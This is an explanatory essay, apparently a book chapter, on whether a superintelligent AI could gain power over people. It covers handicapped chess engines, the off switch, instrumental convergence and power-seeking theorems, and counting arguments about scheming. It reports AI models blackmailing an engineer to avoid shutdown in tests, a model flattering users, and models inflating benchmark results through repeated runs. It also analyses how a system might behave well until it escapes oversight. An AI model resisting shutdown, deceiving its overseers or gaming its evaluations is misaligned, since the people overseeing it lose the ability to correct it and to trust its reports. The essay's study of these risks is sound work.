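*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes an even larger handicap. The engine played without its queen, and its opponent without only a knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these engines, offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize, scoring 20 to 14 overall after losing more games than he won on his first day.

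The Jerusalem report estimates the rating a human needs to break even at slow time controls: about 2600 with an extra knight, 2400 with an extra rook and perhaps 2000 with two extra knights. Putting those estimates into the Elo formula gives the following expected scores for the human.

| Human's rating | Extra knight | Extra rook | Two extra knights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 (world's best) | 76% | 91% | 99% |
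| 2400 (international master) | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| 2000 (strong club player) | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 1600 (average club player) | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |

These figures are rough, particularly in the corners of the table. Weaker players would probably do somewhat better than shown, because the engine often allows early draws by repetition. But the figures still show that resources help people only as far as they can use them. An extra rook makes an international master the engine's equal but is almost worthless to an average club player.

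Time to think matters about as much as material. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the engine without a rook had a performance rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. Some of this gap of nearly 600 points is probably due to the different opponents, since the engine tends to perform better against stronger players. The Jerusalem report attributes the gap mainly to the humans' thinking time. If so, that time helped them about as much as a second extra knight would have.

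Skill also matters less when the stronger player has few options. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from these games, had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess before facing the engine, and eventually beat it when it started without its bishops and knights. Once the engine had only a few pieces left, the commenter could check every move it might make. An engine with only a king left cannot win, however well it plays.

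### How the world differs from a board

In the games described in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a chess engine starts with fewer pieces than its human opponent. The paper recommends them to people who believe that structural advantages usually beat intelligence in a conflict. The games show that a more skilled player can overcome a large material disadvantage. They can't show how an AI system would fare against humanity, because chess differs from the real world in some ways that favor the AI and others that favor humanity.

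Several differences between chess and the real world favour people. Both chess players see the whole board and the rules never change, so an engine can practise against itself millions of times. Nobody can rehearse taking over a country that way, and a plan that depends on how people will react may fail the first time. Grandmasters in these matches also play alone and without computer help, whereas billions of people can consult one another, use other AI systems, change the rules or take away more of the machine's resources partway through.

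Other differences favour the machine. The world offers far more options than a board with 32 pieces, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The machine doesn't have to wait for its turn, so it could leave people as short of time as blitz players. Its handicap can also shrink. A chess engine can't persuade its opponent to give back the queen, but people regularly give AI systems access to email, money and computers because this makes the systems more useful.

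So the machine's starting position matters as much as its skill. A superintelligence confined to answering mathematics questions would be close to a chess player with only a king, while one that ran a company's computers and finances would start with most of its pieces. Narayanan's remedy is to refuse to give AI that kind of control. In the July talk he says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned. That may be right as an ideal, but it will happen only if companies and governments keep turning down something that would save them money.

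### Clever people, trade and the off switch

Power usually comes from getting other people to cooperate, and solving harder problems than they can is not enough. Physicists work for politicians, and few people would guess that heads of government are the most intelligent people in their countries. An AI system would also have to win people's cooperation or find a way to do without it. Such examples are a common objection to the idea that more intelligence brings more power, but they are a limited guide to superintelligence. The differences between people are small compared with those between people and chimpanzees, and a clever person can still do only one person's work. Politicians also have abilities that intelligence tests barely measure, such as judging what others want and building coalitions, and a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have those too.

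Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, shares Pinker's view that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Humans and other primates compete for status because they evolved to, and nobody needs to build such a drive into a machine. This seems correct, but it doesn't count against the second premise, which claims only that a smarter system *could* gain power. Whether an agent would want power as a means to something else is a separate question.

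Trade offers a more hopeful comparison, because stronger and weaker parties often gain by dealing with each other. Suppose that in a day a machine can write 100 reports or grow 50 sacks of grain, and a person can write one report or grow two sacks. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each sack it grows, while the person gives up only half a report. If the machine trades one report for one of the person's sacks, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds however large the machine's lead becomes.

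The calculation leaves out the person's field. If the machine could grow 20 sacks a day there, it would gain more from having the field than from anything the person could grow and sell. The person might do very well by renting the field out if somebody enforces the lease. If nobody does, whether the machine pays for the field or takes it depends on how hard it would be to take. Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not that the weaker party earns enough to live on or keeps its property. Humans are better placed than gorillas because they can negotiate, make contracts and punish those who break them, but this protects them only while they have enough power to enforce the contracts.

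The most popular objection is that people could switch the machine off. A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly says, "If you notice an AI manufacturing paper clips, pull the plug, please." In Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful version, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible would face "immediate shutdown and redesign" if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips. They argue that a system that can't manage such an errand would never get control of anything important, because organisations give new technology responsibility only as it proves reliable.

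The off switch is a good answer to the fear of a stupidly literal machine, because people would notice its mistakes early. For the switch to work, though, people have to notice the problem in time, agree on what it is, and control every computer on which the system runs. They also have to be willing to do without the system, and switching off one that runs a power grid or a bank's payments could itself be a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize part of this difficulty. They warn that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, either the person will start approving decisions without checking them or a less safe competitor will take over the business. They prefer monitoring, restricted access and automatic circuit breakers like those that stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010.

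A system that understood its situation would know about the off switch. If staying on helped it achieve its goals, it would have a reason to behave well until people depended on it or until it was running somewhere else. The off switch currently gives humans a very large advantage, but only if whoever controls it can tell when to use it.

### Capabilities and forecasts in December 2026

Brock asked which capabilities would put humans at a machine's mercy, and how. By the end of 2026, examples had become easier to give, mostly from fields where chance plays no part and nobody has to wait for an experiment.

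In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Proving theorems gives nobody much power directly, but some mathematics is used to secure information. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Still, this is a clear case of intelligence producing something that could bring power, since whoever can break a cipher can read or forge what it protects. Here the companies hold the knowledge and the power that comes with it. To use such knowledge for itself, a model would also need access to computers and enough time before anyone noticed.

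AI systems can also work for much longer without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives figures of about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026, a more than thousandfold increase in about four years. A system that fails half the time still needs close supervision, and Narayanan reports that the accuracy of AI agents rose sharply over roughly the last two years while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

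Research on AI itself matters most for Narayanan's discontinuity, and the evidence there is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended research problems. Every model used the same coding agent to carry out its experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is highly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

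On that measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn find no such acceleration in the models' final scores, where the doubling time has stayed at about 14.6 months. Estimates of how fast AI is improving at research therefore depend a good deal on which of these two reasonable measures one uses.

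TasteVal gives the models a problem to work on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 produced nothing useful. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still failed to match it fully. The test covered only one invention, but it suggests that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

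AI models also have difficulty judging other people's ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had mostly agreed. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

These results fit Narayanan's view that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Forecasts of whether that will continue vary widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who wrote it thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between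 35% and 65%. Later that month, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

The dates make the disagreement look bigger than it is, because replacing AI researchers is a much smaller step than automating all work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's probabilities on the most similar question are roughly two or three times as high. Even 2040 is only fourteen years away, about a third of the time factories took to make good use of electricity.

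## What can be predicted about an agent whose values are unknown

A machine that could gain power over people might never try to. Pinker and LeCun are probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a love of dominance. But a machine could want power as a means to something else, the way people want money. This possibility is the basis for the third premise, that an agent whose values are unknown may well want things that conflict with human control.

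It isn't obvious that anyone can predict anything about an agent whose values are unknown, but *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests three ways to try. The first is to trust that the designers gave the agent the goal they intended. The second, if they copied it from a human brain, is to trust that it inherited human motives. Both require some knowledge of the agent's values. The third, which doesn't, is to ask which means would be useful for nearly any goal.

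### Whether intelligence brings good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis bears on whether fear is rational because there would be little to fear if every sufficiently intelligent agent came to want the right things.

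The thesis has exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid will soon make itself less intelligent. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't imply that all of them are equally likely or equally easy to build.

Bostrom makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom answers believers in objective moral truths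 in the same way. Even if such truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack what it needs to understand them.

Critics object to this definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that working out which goals are worth pursuing could be a form of intelligence, and describes hypothetical AI systems that can dissent from the goals people give them. Müller and Cannon similarly argue that general intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. It suggests that a superintelligent Go player that never concludes it should be doing something else may be right about what its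 goals are, and that humans who keep questioning theirs may be confused.

Many philosophers would dispute this reply's assumption that the Go player has nothing to discover about which goals are worthwhile. But the dispute matters little for safety, because a machine that plans extremely well and never questions its goals is just as dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence and values evolve together. Something similar may be true of networks trained on human writing, which pick up human ideas about good behaviour along with everything else. That would make some combinations of intelligence and goals much more likely than others, without making the rest impossible.

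*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment, from a weak version, on which each such pair is compatible in at least some environment. The third premise requires only the weak version, plus some reason to think that AI training could produce a bad combination of intelligence and goal.

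### Means that suit almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could do harm. It predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with other things they want. Similarly, a machine might resist being switched off because that would interfere with its goals.

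Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis and names five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay switched on, to calculate more digits. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop calculating.

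An agent with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. Suppose it wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop unless it loses something by checking or has a better use for the resources.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might not want more intelligence if it can rely on expert advice. Some organisms even stop needing intelligence they already have, as when the larva of the sea squirt attaches itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its own brain. Resources are useful for almost any goal, but acquiring them may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful competitors.

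A small calculation shows how anyone can get a prediction out of ignorance. Suppose an agent has two options. One leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off. The other keeps *k* different outcomes open, and the agent can pick whichever it likes later. Nobody knows its goals, so we draw the *utility* of each outcome, a number for how much the agent wants it, independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent takes the first option only if its favourite is the single outcome there, so it prefers the second with probability

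*P* = *k* / (*k* + 1).

If one option keeps *m* outcomes open and the other keeps *n* separate ones open, the agent prefers the second with probability *n*/(*m* + *n*). When the first keeps only one open, this probability is 75% for *n* = 3 and 99% for *n* = 99. When each keeps two open, it is 50%, and we can't predict which option the agent will prefer.

The prediction depends entirely on one option leaving more outcomes open than the other. The calculation also assumes that the agent can get any open outcome with certainty and without giving anything up, and that there is a correct way to count outcomes.

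### What follows from ignorance alone

The philosopher Christian Tarsney drops the first of these assumptions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The paper describes an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney admits that this is a substantial assumption about how the agent reasons, but it leaves open what the agent wants.

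To represent ignorance of its goals, he draws the whole utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable they are. An agent that values paperclips at 0.9 and staples at 0.2 is exactly as likely as one that values them the other way round.
- It is *regular*, meaning that it doesn't rule out any kind of utility function. With *n* outcomes, each utility function is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube, and every region of the cube with a positive volume must have a positive probability.
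- The agent almost certainly cares about something. The probability that it values all outcomes equally is zero.

Symmetry is enough for the *k*/(*k* + 1) result as long as there are no ties, even if the utilities aren't independent. Regularity ensures that when an option adds a real possibility, some of the agents we might be facing will want it.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. He compares these ranges in four ways and proves a different result for each.

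| Option A gives more power than option B if | A random agent is then |
|---|---|
| A includes every lottery in B, and more | more likely to choose A |
| A extends the range of B in every direction | practically certain to choose A |
| A includes every lottery in B, and more, once we relabel the outcomes in B | at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends the range of B in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes in B | more likely to choose A |

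Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, while one that survives could get the same result by doing nothing and usually has other options too. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second row if they help with everything. An agent in that position would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get A.

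Few real choices fit the first two rows, because almost every action rules something out. Relabelling allows comparisons between options that lead to different outcomes, such as the one outcome and the *k* others in the calculation above. But relabelling has limits, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will do.

His proof uses a pair of options, which can be illustrated with four outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. Option B lets it favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Tarsney's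 three conditions don't determine which kind of agent is more common, so neither option counts as the more powerful one. An AI system might face a similar choice between a secure position and a chance of wider influence, and we could not use instrumental convergence to predict which it would take.

*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The agent may still have to risk something to get it. Let *p* be the probability that a bid for absolute power succeeds, *v* the utility the agent expects if it doesn't try, and *f* the utility of failing. If its favourite outcome is worth 1, it gains by trying when *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *v*, which means

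*p* > (*v* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If failure is worth 0, the threshold is *v*. An agent would need a more than 90% chance of success if it expects 0.9 from cooperating, but just over 20% if it expects 0.2.

Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts a lot about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up or risk a great deal to get it. It predicts much less about agents in a crowded world where nobody can hope for such power. The third premise depends partly on the second, because the more power a system could realistically gain, the safer it is to predict that it would want it.

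An agent can also want power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so meek that they would accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, and people probably wouldn't defer to a machine that wanted their farmland.

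### Shutdown as a dead end

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known theorem on this subject. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In this model, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent takes actions to move between them and receives a reward in each. A reward *t* steps in the future counts for *γ*^*t* as much as an immediate one, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total discounted reward.

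They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can get from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it gets only one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there forever gets the better of two draws, which is 2/3 on average.

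These averages depend on which reward functions are likely, and Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action best. Suppose the futures open after going right include a relabelled copy of the futures open after going left, and the agent can't reach either set by another route. Then going right is best under at least as many versions as going left, because swapping the rewards between the two copies turns each version that favours left into a different version that favours right.

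An agent that is switched off can never leave that state, so an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future will usually prefer to end up in a different one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left means being killed by a ghost, which leads only to the "game over" state, whereas the other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

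Even in this model, the agent isn't always more likely to choose the state with more power. In one counterexample, the first of two states has power 3/4 and gives access to three places where the agent could settle, while the second has power 2/3 and gives access to only two of those places. The agent still heads for the second state with probability 2/3, because that is how often its favourite place is one of the two, and getting there through the first state would take longer.

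Turner and colleagues' theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. But trained systems are rarely optimal, and designers try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random. Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replaces the theorem's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. The calculation with *k* outcomes has the same weakness, because its result depends on how many outcomes we divide being switched off into. With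 a single switched-off outcome, the probability that an agent prefers keeping three other outcomes open is 75%. If we divide the switched-off outcome into nine ways of counting sheep, the probability falls to 3/12, or 25%.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is that agents really would go to Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it wants. The second response is surely right, and it means the theorem still holds but is much harder to apply.

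Defenders of the theorem could answer that whether an agent is switched off makes a difference to many goals, while the choice of sheep makes a difference to very few. That seems true, but it is a claim about what goals are like, so the argument no longer assumes complete ignorance of the agent's goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

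1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

In his definition, Bostrom goes straight from the first claim to the second. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim is much stronger than the second. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

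Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't support the third claim. They define power as an agent's ability to achieve whatever it wants, which would also be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales. Avoiding shutdown also falls well short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

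The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has similar doubts. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that disempowering humans could close some options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up. Tarsney concedes that his own first results are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences, such as the risks an agent would take for the sake of power.

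Misalignment comes in degrees, so a misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous. Thorstad notes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that what it could realistically gain would outweigh that loss.

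Thorstad's criticism works against anyone who claims to have shown that a superintelligence would *probably* seize power. It is weaker against the third premise, which requires only a realistic possibility of conflict. The bank example is convincing because we know roughly what Thorstad values. We can't assume that an unknown agent has similar scruples, or that it has none.

Bostrom points out that an agent may cooperate only while doing so serves its goal, so good behaviour wouldn't settle the question. Tarsney is right that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about", but neither his results nor those of Turner and colleagues show that the chance is 50%.

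### From most possible goals to one system's goals

AI training doesn't shuffle values at random, so a new system's goals aren't probably dangerous just because most possible goals are, though people often get such a probability this way. Thorstad gives a simple example. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Exchanging the two numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal. But a longer list of crimes doesn't make it any more likely that he could have turned out a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random.

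*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the most sustained attack on this kind of reasoning. It responds to an argument by Carlsmith about *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. According to the argument, a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

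Belrose and Pope use the same reasoning to reach the false conclusion that trained networks should memorise their examples and fail on everything else, which is known as *overfitting*. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for nearly all the other pairs. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly overfit, but it learned to add pairs it hadn't seen.

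An experiment cited by Belrose and Pope shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on anything else. Many of these networks were close neighbours of the one that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time on new data. Ordinary training is evidently strongly biased, usually towards networks that generalise well.

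Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. The crudest division, into the event happening or not happening, gives every event a probability of 50%.

The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a paradox named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, how likely is a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) to be longer than a side of the triangle?

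- If we choose both ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, it is 1/4.

All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, but each defines them differently. The same weakness appears in Dreamland, where dividing the switched-off state into several states changes the answer without changing anything an agent is likely to care about.

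The most common reply is that a network's parameter settings are more relevant to count than functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them correctly predicts that networks will generalise. One commenter on the essay argues that most simple goals would still be bad, so the worry survives. Another objects that once we weight goals by simplicity, the conclusion no longer depends on counting them. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 60%.

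Training can also correct a goal more easily than the counting argument suggests. In one experiment, a system played a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this, even though countless stranger goals also fit the new games.

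A more serious reply is that bad goals are harder to detect than overfitting. An overfitted network gives wrong answers on new problems, so its developers notice. A sufficiently capable agent with a bad goal has a reason to give the right answers in training and in tests. Its good results would show that it understood what people wanted, but not that it wanted the same thing. The commenter who makes this point accepts that it doesn't apply to systems that can't scheme, and that deception takes extra computation, which may make it slightly less likely. A superintelligence could scheme, though the system in the coin game certainly didn't.

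Belrose and Pope also question whether AI systems will have goals in the required sense. They imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in its training connects blackmail with fewer lawsuits. This is a good reason not to treat every apparent objective inside a network as the system's true aim. It is less reassuring about systems that developers train to pursue long projects on their own.

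Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting arguments can't justify such a low figure, because showing that a count is no evidence for scheming leaves open how likely scheming is. They also give some reasons to think scheming is unlikely. For example, training favours functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. But they give these reasons only briefly, and 0.1% is a very confident estimate to base on them.

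The forum post takes a more moderate view, that counts of possible goals provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. In the discussion below the post, its author compares AI with animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Judging by the count alone, we would expect intelligent animals almost never to have legs. Evolution made legs common because they were useful. Nobody knows whether it is as easy to design a training process that makes concern for people common, and we can't find out by listing possible goals.

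## How well the values of today's AI systems are known

The fourth premise is that people know little about the values of today's AI systems. Researchers can study these systems, which is more informative than listing goals a system might have. Developers can usually predict how a model will answer an ordinary question, but they find it much harder to explain why it answers that way, and therefore to predict what it would do in a situation its training didn't cover.

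### From predicting text to playing a part

Training starts with predicting text, and a network can't continue a story well without keeping track of what the characters know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it had completed only this first stage. The model was given a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job, and it continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm one.

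At this point the network can write in the voice of a saint, a swindler or a robot from a science-fiction film. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the network so that the Assistant's answers score better. Marks and colleagues think this training mostly determines the Assistant's character. They are unsure how complete this account is and whether the network also has aims of its own, separate from the character's.

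Training adjusts a model based only on its behaviour, because the score for an answer doesn't show why the model gave it. An assistant that cares about the user and one that only wants approval may give identical answers, and training would reward both equally.

### Two ways for training to miss

The reward used in training can measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people more, against OpenAI's own published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals.

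A made-up example shows how a weight can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the reward is quality plus *w* times approval, the flattering answer gets the higher reward when 5 + 9*w* > 8 + 5*w*, or *w* > 0.75. A developer could therefore reward flattery unintentionally by setting *w* to 0.8 instead of 0.7.

Training can also reward the right behaviour and still produce a disposition that leads to the wrong behaviour in other situations, as with the video-game system that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in conversation, but in 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios and let them act on their own, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being switched off.

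Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and a dilemma. They hypothesize that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to act. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on playing a character with that name.

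Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the same sort of temptation in very similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. Examples with better reasoning worked far better. None of this shows that Claude 4 had a lasting wish to survive. It may only have been playing a part, but the same behaviour could still harm a real engineer.

Developers publish rules for their models, so outsiders can check how well the models follow them. Ahmed and colleagues wrote test questions for every rule and had each company's model judge its own answers. By that measure, Anthropic's models followed their rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These models are now old, and the judging was sometimes unreasonable. For example, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule on emergencies asked for disclaimers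 and generic advice. The percentages therefore depend partly on the wording of the rules.

### What models prefer when asked

A more direct approach is to ask models what they want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, which had to choose one of each pair. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen to predict the choices as well as possible:

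*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. The utilities predicted the models' choices well, and did so better for larger models. No set of utilities would predict the choices of a model that answered at random. The largest models' preferences were circular (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) less than 1% of the time.

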